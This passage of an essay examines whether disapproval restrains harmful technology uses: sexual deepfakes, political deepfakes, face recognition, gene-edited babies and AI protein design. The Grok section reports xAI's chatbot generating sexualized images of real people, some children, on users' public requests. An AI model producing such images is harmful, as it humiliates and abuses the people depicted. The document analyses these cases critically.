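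*‘It’s still abuse’* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), a later survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, varied who was in the picture and what the maker did with it. Respondents strongly condemned deepfakes overall, but they objected less if the target was a celebrity than if it was the maker's partner, and less if the maker kept the image for personal use than if they passed it on. Public disapproval is therefore weaker for deepfakes kept private, whose makers are also the hardest to catch.

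### How many people have made one?

A newer study by Umbach's team found that 3.2% of adults in the same three countries admitted having made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake without consent, according to a news report, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026). The figure was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Overall, 18% of adults had deliberately viewed such images, including 29% of men and 8% of women.

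In the ten-country survey, 1.8% of respondents admitted making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake, and 2.2% said they had been victims. In a newer study, 3.2% admitted this, but the increase is poor evidence of growth because the newer study covered fewer countries and counted photos as well as videos. Among American adults, the share was 2.6% both times, so either the practice had barely spread or people had become less willing to admit it.

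Crest's survey gives a lower figure, which covers only making sexual deepfakes. Five percent of respondents had made a deepfake of any kind. Of those, 34% had made a sexual one of someone they knew and 14% of someone they did not know. Depending on how many had done both, that is between 1.7% and 2.4% of all respondents, or at most about 40 people. These surveys all asked people directly, and such answers can be unreliable when the truth is shameful, as they were with the athletes who denied doping.

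Estimates for teenagers vary even more. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection charity Thorn, found that 6% of teenagers had been victims and 10% personally knew one. In another study, of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18, more than a third said someone had made deepfake nudes of them, according to Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*. Different ways of recruiting teenagers or wording the question could produce a gap that large, so neither figure is settled.

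The number of teenagers who have made a sexual deepfake is even harder to estimate. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a 2026 survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which nearly one in five had made sexualized AI imagery or knew someone who had. That result is possible even if very few teenagers have made any. For example, if one teenager in 250 had made such an image, and each teenager would hear about it if any of 50 friends and classmates had, 18% would know a maker. If most makers keep quiet, the true number could be much higher.

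### Friends who approve

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made and shared sexual deepfakes and 15 victims. The offenders had often shown the images to friends, commonly in private chat groups, and none had faced legal consequences. One avoided photographs that could be traced to him, so he did fear being found out, but several enjoyed the attention from people who did not object.

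Friends often praised the skill involved. One man said his friends were in awe and asked how he had made the picture, and that nobody told him not to send it. Another belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people altered and shared pictures of a member's former girlfriend. A couple raised concerns, but the rest decided she was an acceptable target because she had posted the original pictures on a subscription site.

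Flynn and colleagues interpret these accounts with an idea from sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who argued in 1957 that people can accept a rule and still break it by finding reasons why it does not apply to them. Some of the offenders said the picture was a joke and did no harm. One said his former partner had cheated on him and deserved it. Another, who had sent graphic fakes of a former partner to groups of colleagues, called them art. Someone who reasons this way could sincerely say in a survey that sexual deepfakes are harmful while believing that his own are not.

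The larger survey found similar motives. Makers most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Condemnation may do little to restrain this last group, because they are counting on other people to think less of the victim.

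Friends who would not object to a sexual deepfake are not hard to find. Crest's survey suggests that one person in four would accept one or feel neutral about it. If everyone had five close friends chosen at random, about one person in ten would have at least three who did not object. The real share is probably higher, because friends tend to be alike and acceptance was more common among men under 45, people who watch pornography and people with misogynistic views.

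Strangers online, who are unlikely to meet the victim, can also provide approval. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read 1,000 opening posts from a section of a large anonymous message board and found that 86% were requests for sexual fakes. Requesters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. Someone who would be ashamed to ask a friend for a sexual fake of a colleague can ask there without anyone at the office finding out.

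Flynn and colleagues interviewed only people who had made sexual deepfakes, so the interviews cannot show how many others refrained because of disapproval. All ten offenders had also shared their images, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who make them and show nobody. Most adults have never made a sexual deepfake, but disapproval may not be the reason, since many of them probably never wanted to.

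AI can now generate pornographic images that don't resemble any real person, which may draw some people who only want pornography away from deepfakes. These images are no use to someone who wants to humiliate a former partner or impress classmates, because the picture has to show someone they know.

### Shame falls on the victim

A woman who appears in a sexual deepfake can lose her reputation without having done anything. Döring and Le attribute this to sexual double standards, under which people already judge women more harshly than men for their sexuality. They argue that male targets face no equivalent. Flynn and colleagues' interviews suggest a partial exception. Two men had mocked male friends by making images of them in sexual situations with men, a joke that depended instead on the stigma attached to being gay.

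Some people blame the victim when someone else leaks a real nude picture. When Thorn asked students who was at fault if a nude selfie became public, 28% said only the person in it and 51% said the person who leaked it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers who created deepfake nudes* (2024). A deepfake victim took no picture, so there should be less to blame her for, but that helps only if people believe the picture is fake.

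Shame keeps many victims quiet. One woman told Flynn and colleagues that she was too embarrassed to go to the police and did not want to think about it. Others compared themselves with victims of physical violence and decided their own cases were not serious enough to report. Those who did go to the police got little help. Police advised one to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo.

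In Britain, only 4% of the people who reported abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline also reported it to the police, according to the NPCC, so the police would have missed most of these cases even if they had caught every offender reported to them. The helpline deals with real images as well as fakes, and some callers may only have wanted a picture removed.

Children have similar reasons for silence. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* lists shame, self-blame and the fear of not being believed among the barriers to telling anyone. In Fowler's survey, two-thirds of teenagers worried about appearing in sexual AI images, but only 20% had discussed it with a trusted adult. Preteens have become less likely to tell anyone about an online sexual experience of any kind, according to Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Speaking up can also go badly. A middle school in Louisiana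 expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making nude images of her and her friends (Common Sense Media, 2026).

Stigma that keeps victims silent protects offenders, because in the use-or-hide model a victim's silence lowers the chance that anyone will discover the maker. Victims may also expect more blame than they would get. In the ten-country survey, most respondents in every country strongly rejected the idea that people shouldn't get upset about a fake sexual video of themselves. If victims knew how common this view is, more might come forward, just as Saudi men changed their behavior after learning what other men thought.

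### When a leading site closed

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a bill against publishing intimate images without consent. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service. Nobody has confirmed whether the bill was the reason. The decisive pressure seems to have come from a supplier, not from members leaving out of shame.

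Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a synthetic control to study what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They compared each section that contained sexual fakes with the same site's other pornography sections, weighted so that their average closely followed it before the bill passed. They treated any later gap as the combined effect of the bill and the closure.

| Site and section | Extra posts per week | When the rise began |
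|---|---|---|
| First forum, sexual fakes | 737 | Mid-March, before the bill passed |
| Second forum, AI-generated images | 103 | After the closure, mostly from mid-June |
| Anonymous message board, requests | 3,294 | Around the time of the closure |

The evidence for the message board is the weakest because the site was offline for 11 days in April and there were only nine comparison sections. On the second forum, the sections for doctored pictures and for celebrities showed no clear change. Many pictures in its AI-generated section may show people who do not exist.

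Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved to other sites instead of declining. Similarly, MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum. But people moving from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the increase of more than 4,000 posts a week elsewhere. Its members had published about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and even if they were posting more by the end, they are unlikely to account for all of the increase.

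Better image generators probably account for some of the rest, since they would have increased sexual fakes without affecting the other kinds of pornography used as the comparison. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the bill and the closure reduced sexual deepfakes, but much weaker reason to think they caused an increase. The closure may still have helped some victims by making older videos harder to find, which a count of new posts would not show.

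### The outcry over Grok

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X. Users began asking it in public replies to sexualize photographs of real people, and the results appeared in the same conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced millions of sexualized images within weeks, including some of children.

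Governments reacted quickly. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened investigations. X first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. A few days later, it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Users, campaigners and governments all protested at about the same time, so we can't say how much each influenced X, but it tightened its rules as official threats mounted.

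The changes did not end the practice. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026. They examined about 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image and found that about 1,500 (3%) contained a sexualized image of a real person made without consent. Such images appeared throughout the period. About 81% of the targets looked feminine, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

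Fontana and colleagues have no comparable sample from January, so the 3% could follow a steep fall or almost none. They also could not see images that people made with Grok in private or with other services. So nobody knows how many of the people who stopped asking Grok in public stopped altogether and how many continued elsewhere.

Many users made these requests publicly, but exposure matters little to them if the people who find out do not know their real names or are not people they care about. Public replies on X can also attract an audience that enjoys the result.

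Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, argued in July 2026 that people should shun apps that undress people in photographs and the use of Grok for similar purposes, but that social norms had not yet caught up with the technology. He was writing about a Minnesota law against such tools, which Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, had sued to block. Masnick thinks the law is too broad, violates the right to free speech, and lets Musk present himself as a martyr. If he is right, a badly drafted law could weaken the norm it was meant to support.

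### What the Take It Down Act can do

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover people who make a deepfake but don't publish it or threaten to.

Legal duties can make platforms remove content when their own rules do not. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported intimate images on X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual. It quickly removed those reported as copyright violations, which American law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on. The Act tries to give victims a similar legal claim.

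The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty to remove images, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that in June the department seized websites that had published fake nudes of women without their consent. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain about platforms that missed the deadline. These steps show that officials are using the new powers, but not how many images platforms have removed or whether the owners of the seized sites have opened new ones.

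The 48-hour rule also depends on someone asking for the image to be removed. Victims who are too ashamed to tell the police may find it easier to fill in an online form, but other victims will not know that the image exists. Where the rule works, it may not reduce the number of deepfakes people make, but it limits how many people see them, and each additional viewer can add to the harm.

A law Britain passed in June 2025 makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The law could show people who make deepfakes for their own use that others disapprove, but only if they hear about it. In April 2025, after the government had announced its plan for the new law, only 14% of people Crest surveyed were aware of the deepfake law then in force.

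### Do voters punish political deepfakes?

Most Americans also object to fakes that show people saying things they never said. *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (Boston University, 2025) reports that 84% of respondents agreed that people should be protected from unauthorized use of their voice and likeness, with large majorities across the political spectrum. Politicians need public approval more than most people do, so one might expect them to avoid deepfakes.

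Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke tested this in 2024 with a survey and two experiments involving 7,635 Americans. They distinguished between using AI for running campaigns, reaching voters and deceiving voters. People disliked deception most, and learning about it made them more likely to support a halt to AI development. But it did not substantially lower their opinion of the party responsible. A party could therefore benefit from deceiving voters while people directed much of the blame at AI in general.

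Party loyalty probably explains part of this. A voter who dislikes a deepfake may still think the other party would govern worse, and can't vote against the advertisement alone. A campaign that would be happy to do without deepfakes may also use them if it expects its rival to.

Deceivers can sometimes be punished by other means. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted he was behind it, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. A jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025.

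Some Republicans used deepfakes openly in the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections. In October 2025, the party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke words that the real Schumer had said to a news outlet, but not on camera. In November, the campaign of Mike Collins, who was running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake in which Senator Jon Ossoff said things he had never said.

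Fear of disapproval evidently did not stop these campaigns. But two advertisements cannot show how many others considered using a deepfake and decided against it, or how many spread one anonymously. Comparing deepfakes across several elections also would not show whether disapproval restrains their use, because the tools became much cheaper and more convincing from one election to the next.

### Satire and deception

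Disapproval is easier to justify when a deepfake deceives people than when it mocks someone. In September 2025, Trump posted an AI video that showed Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, in a sombrero and a false mustache. Few viewers can have believed that Jeffries had dressed that way. Critics called the video racist, an objection to its message that would have applied equally to a cartoon.

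A label does not always separate deception from satire. The Schumer video carried a small notice that AI had generated it, but viewers could easily miss the notice and think the video was real. An absurd video may mislead nobody even without a label. The better test is whether ordinary viewers would be misled about what a politician said or did. Applying this test takes judgment, and supporters of the politician responsible are likely to be lenient. A norm against all AI images of politicians would be simpler to apply, but it would also discourage harmless satire.

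Sexual deepfakes are different because a victim can suffer even when everyone knows the image is fake. One of the men Flynn and colleagues interviewed thought a sexual deepfake was harmless if it was clearly a joke. That reasoning might excuse a cartoon of a senator, but classmates who share a fake nude of a girl can humiliate her even if none of them believes it is real.

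## Can disapproval restrain companies and lone actors?

Disapproval may threaten a technology company more than a political party, because the company's customers, advertisers and staff can leave more easily than loyal voters can. Face search, which identifies a stranger from a photograph, shows how far this threat restrains companies, since several could build it but only some chose to sell it.

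### Face search

Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that face search was the one technology the company had built and held back, because it was too dangerous in the hands of, for example, a dictator. *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023) reports that Facebook, now Meta, also built such a tool and did not release it. The privacy association IAPP reports that the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth told colleagues in 2021 that identifying someone at a dinner party by their face was "hugely controversial".

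In *'I'd never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before'*, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill recalls a federal workshop in Washington where companies, officials and privacy advocates tried to agree on rules for face recognition. They all agreed on only one thing, that nobody should release an app that identifies strangers. This was close to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, since each company could expect the others not to release such an app and to condemn any company that did.

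The founders of the startup Clearview AI were outside that circle. Hoan Ton-That, who built its technology, had previously made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photographs. Clearview copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites and offered its app to hotels, property companies and billionaires. Hill explains in Hendrix (2023) and in *Your Face Belongs to Us* that a former New York police officer then introduced the company to his old department, and Clearview gave free trials to almost any officer who asked. When Hill learned of the app in November 2019, more than 200 law enforcement agencies were using it and the public had never heard of it.

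Hill's exposé in January 2020 caused an outcry. Facebook, Google and other companies sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop (Hill, *Your Face Is Not Your Own*, 2021). But police officers were the people whose opinion mattered to Clearview, and they liked the product because it helped them find child abusers and, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023), people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021. In September 2025, the US immigration agency ICE signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview (Immigration Policy Tracking Project). By February 2026, its database held more than 60 billion images.

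Law limited Clearview more than condemnation did. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that the company had broken the law, and it left Europe, although by 2023 it had not paid any of its fines. In Illinois, which requires consent to use people's faceprints, Clearview settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to private companies or individuals. The public can still use PimEyes, a face search website that two hackers in Poland developed.

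Reputation probably helped to keep face search out of Google's and Facebook's products, which billions of people use. It is hard to say how much, because the companies also risked lawsuits under Illinois's 2008 law. Outrage can also fade quickly. One vendor told Hill that he had expected to go out of business after the public learned that cameras had scanned fans' faces at the 2001 Super Bowl. After the September 11 attacks that year, people called him to ask for the same technology in schools and airports.

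### Face recognition in smart glasses

In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and other online services and showed that they could identify strangers on the subway within about a minute. They did not release their software. Meta was exploring face recognition for its glasses by 2025, according to a report described by the news site UploadVR.

In February 2026, the New York Times reported on internal Meta documents about Name Tag, a smart-glasses feature that would let wearers identify people and get information about them. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), one version under consideration would have recognized anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. A memo suggested launching during a "dynamic political environment", when Meta expected its critics to be busy with other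 things. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta abandon the plan.

On June 4, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put much of the system, switched off, into an app downloaded more than 50 million times. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, the independent researcher Buchodi (2026) triggered the code with a test photograph and got the alert "Person Recognized". Buchodi stressed that this did not show Meta was identifying anyone, since ordinary users could not switch the feature on.

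The next version of Meta's app, released a day after the exposé, contained almost none of this code. According to WIRED, Meta had just called the reporting misleading and said the feature did not exist, and it would not say why it had removed the code or whether it still planned to launch the feature. The digital rights group EFF counted the removal as a victory but saw no "permanent change of heart", noting that Meta had given up face recognition once before. In 2021, after years of controversy and an Illinois lawsuit that cost it $650 million, Meta announced that it would delete more than a billion Facebook users' faceprints. Texas later obtained $1.4 billion over similar claims.

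Deleting the code may have ended the project or may only have made it harder for outsiders to follow. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reports that a Meta patent published in August describes using face recognition to make highlight reels of a wearer's evening, though companies patent many things they never sell. The products listed in *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a report on the company's September launch event, include no face recognition. They include Meta's first glasses without a camera, but privacy may not have been the reason for leaving it out, since these glasses are also lighter and need less power.

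Disapproval has so far delayed a product that Meta seems to have been nearly ready to launch. The memo about timing also shows that the company expected criticism to hurt, or it would have had no reason to wait until its critics were busy.

### Do companies budget for shame?

The technology writer Anil Dash doubts that embarrassment can stop AI companies. In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI* (2026), he argues that investors and chief executives have "priced the costs of shame into their business plans". He points out that many people are half-embarrassed to be on Facebook but stay on it, and the company still earns money from them. He thinks shaming people for using AI mostly makes them quieter about it.

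Suppose that 30 of every 100 users are ashamed of a service and 2 of them leave. Their friends may think many more have left, because the other 28 have stopped mentioning it. But the company can see from its login records that it has lost only 2% of its users.

Dash's other example is #DeleteUber. In January 2017, people accused Uber of undermining a taxi drivers' protest against Trump's travel ban, and reports at the time said that about 200,000 people deleted their accounts, roughly 0.5% of Uber's 40 million monthly users. Dash says the campaign scared Uber's leaders briefly, but they adapted and most people forgot why they were angry. The boycott did win something, since Uber's chief executive left Trump's business advisory council within a week, but this did not affect how Uber treated its drivers or riders.

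Dash wants critics to offer people better tools instead of scolding them. This fits evidence from smoking and drink-driving that people give up a practice more easily when they have an acceptable alternative. His essay is an argument rather than a study, and it deals with shame aimed at users. Employees can put a different kind of pressure on a company, because skilled engineers are expensive to replace and know what it is building.

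In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The protest changed the company's decision. But the Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

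Two later cases followed a similar course. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software, and Microsoft promised not to sell its own to American police until a federal law governed it. Clearview kept selling its software to the police. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud storage and AI services, after months of staff protests and a Guardian report that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

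Dash is therefore right that companies can outlast embarrassed users, but wrong if he means that they never give way. Public anger has ended some contracts, especially when staff joined in and the contract was a small part of the business. Google's share of Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while the company's 2017 revenue was about $110 billion. It is much harder to find a case where protest alone made a company abandon a product it depended on. xAI tightened the rules for Grok's sexualized images, but governments were threatening to act at the time.

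### Gene-edited babies

Scientists care a great deal about their colleagues' opinions because those colleagues review their papers, award their grants and decide whom to hire. Peer disapproval should therefore restrain scientists more than it restrains companies.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the DNA of twin girls when they were embryos. He expected a Nobel Prize, according to the science historian Matthew Cobb on the podcast Distillations. Instead, scientists around the world condemned him as reckless, because the technique was new and nobody knew its full risks. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

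The norm against making gene-edited babies already existed in 2018, but it did not stop He Jiankui. Some of his peers had told him they disapproved. The Stanford researcher Matthew Porteus said he had spent much of a meeting in early 2018 explaining why the plan was wrong, and had assumed that He would drop it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement, objected by email and asked not to hear any more about it. Neither man alerted the public, which left He free to continue in secret.

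Nobody is publicly known to have produced another gene-edited baby since He's experiment. The law professor Henry Greely told the Financial Times, in *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026), that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done what He did "if they had the money and stupidity". If so, the condemnation may have deterred many people. But China also made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, and many other countries ban the practice, so disapproval cannot be the whole explanation.

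He Jiankui still does gene-editing research. In 2024 he said that private donors in China and America were funding it and that some had offered to send him to countries with lax rules to continue his earlier work (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024). He said he had refused and would use only animals and nonviable embryos.

Investors and some established scientists have become more willing to support embryo editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that in 2025 Brian Armstrong, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he was ready to fund an embryo-editing startup. A New York company, Manhattan Genomics, recruited a prominent fertility doctor and two biologists from a major primate research center as contributors. Its co-founder Cathy Tie has since started another embryo-editing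 company (Cross, 2026, *Q&A*). In June 2026, American scientists reported editing human embryos with a more precise technique, though they did not intend to start any pregnancies (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*).

Critics disagree about whether to shun people who want to edit embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes the practice, objected when the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, invited Tie to debate a Harvard law professor. It argued that the invitation lent her credibility, and Tie said that early-stage startups don't usually get such opportunities. The geneticist Samira Kiani defended inviting He to a scientific meeting in 2023, telling Fortune (2023) that it would be naive to think he would go away if nobody talked to him. Shunning someone may deter others, but it also means fewer colleagues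 know what that person is doing.

### The protein designers' pledge

Scientists now use AI to design new proteins, including possible medicines, but the same tools might help someone design a toxin. In 2024, more than 170 scientists who lead research teams in the field signed voluntary commitments, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to report concerning practices, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

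The last promise, to avoid DNA suppliers that don't screen orders, is the most practical. A designed protein can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and that usually requires synthetic DNA. A supplier that screens orders can stop even a customer who feels no shame. But if only the signatories avoid suppliers that don't screen, a person with bad intentions can still use one, so the promise protects the public mainly by directing business to suppliers that do.

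The number of signatures measures public support for the norm, much as the athletes' attitudes to doping did, but not how many scientists follow it when nobody is looking. No scandal comparable to He's has tested whether signatories would report a colleague. The pledge also leaves room for disagreement because, as The Decoder reports, its supporters generally favor open access to AI tools but accept limits where a tool poses unresolved risks.

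The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA released in 2025, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, sacrificing some of its usefulness for studying them. But they released the model for anyone to download, and other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training it further. One team can undo a precaution like this even if almost everyone else in the field respects it.

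### When one actor is enough

If a norm leads nine in ten people to stop, it prevents roughly nine-tenths of a harm that adds up across many people, such as the harm from undisclosed AI essays or sexual deepfakes. But it may do almost nothing to prevent a harm that one person can cause alone, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen.

Suppose 1,000 people could cause such a harm, and each decides independently whether to do so. If each acts with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000.

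| Chance that each person acts | Average number who act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

In the second row, the norm deters nine out of ten people who would have acted in the first, but the harm is still more likely than not. Deterring nine out of ten of the rest lowers the chance of harm much more. A norm against a harm that one person can cause therefore reduces the risk little until almost everyone follows it, after which each further improvement makes a large difference. Even the risk in the last row adds up over time. If each person has a 0.01% chance of acting each year, the chance that someone acts within ten years is 63%.

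Face search combines both kinds of harm. The other companies' restraint could not keep the technology from the police, because one company was enough to supply it. But the number of people whom stalkers or officials can identify also depends on how many people have the tool, so it still matters that Google has not put it on every phone.

### The unilateralist's curse

People acting alone can cause harm even with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which anyone can act alone and everyone wants what is best for all. Each person estimates the value of the action, and some estimates are too high, so the most optimistic person may go ahead even if the action is harmful. A larger group is more likely to include someone optimistic enough to act.

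"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models each person's estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. A historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

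Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best rule for two people is to act only if their own estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and for four people the threshold is about 1. They can also follow the group's decision while privately disagreeing with it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that customs can serve this purpose. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such information.

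Disapproval can support this kind of restraint, because someone who expects colleagues to condemn an action has a reason to ask why those colleagues think it is wrong. It works best on people like Austin, who mean well and might listen. It is unlikely to restrain a terrorist, who wants the harm and may welcome the condemnation.

Conformity can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone does more good than harm overall, and objects that people cite the curse to hold others back. Bostrom and colleagues include leaks of secret government documents among their examples, and a norm that stops a reckless scientist could also silence someone who wants to expose one. The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a good action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto.

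### Norms earlier in the chain

The calculation with 1,000 people assumes that they already have the skills and money and that nobody will stop them. Norms can affect all three. Students may avoid a disreputable specialty, investors may refuse to fund it, and a colleague may report a dangerous project before it is finished.

Suppose 1% of the 1,000 would still like to act, but disapproval halves the number who learn the necessary skills, halves each remaining person's chance of finding money, and leads colleagues to stop half of the funded projects. The chance that someone succeeds falls from almost 100% to 71%. If disapproval removes four-fifths at each step instead of half, the chance falls to 8%. No single effect would be enough, since removing four-fifths at just one step would still leave an 86% chance.

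Embryo editing shows that disapproval may not reliably cut off funding. Most investors might refuse on principle, but a project needs only one willing billionaire, so funding partly raises the same problem as lone actors.

Reporting has the opposite advantage, because a single report can be enough to stop a project. If 20 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does is 18%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 88%. Making silence shameful may therefore prevent more harm than adding to the shame of the act itself, which everyone may already condemn. Porteus and Mello both disapproved of He's plan, and a norm of reporting might have led one of them to report it.

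Disapproval from colleagues can restrain someone only if those colleagues know what the person is doing. AI systems can already do some of the work of a research team, so a person who once needed 20 helpers may come to need only a few, or none. The company that runs the AI might then be the only one able to notice, and if the person downloads a model and runs it at home, no company would be watching either.
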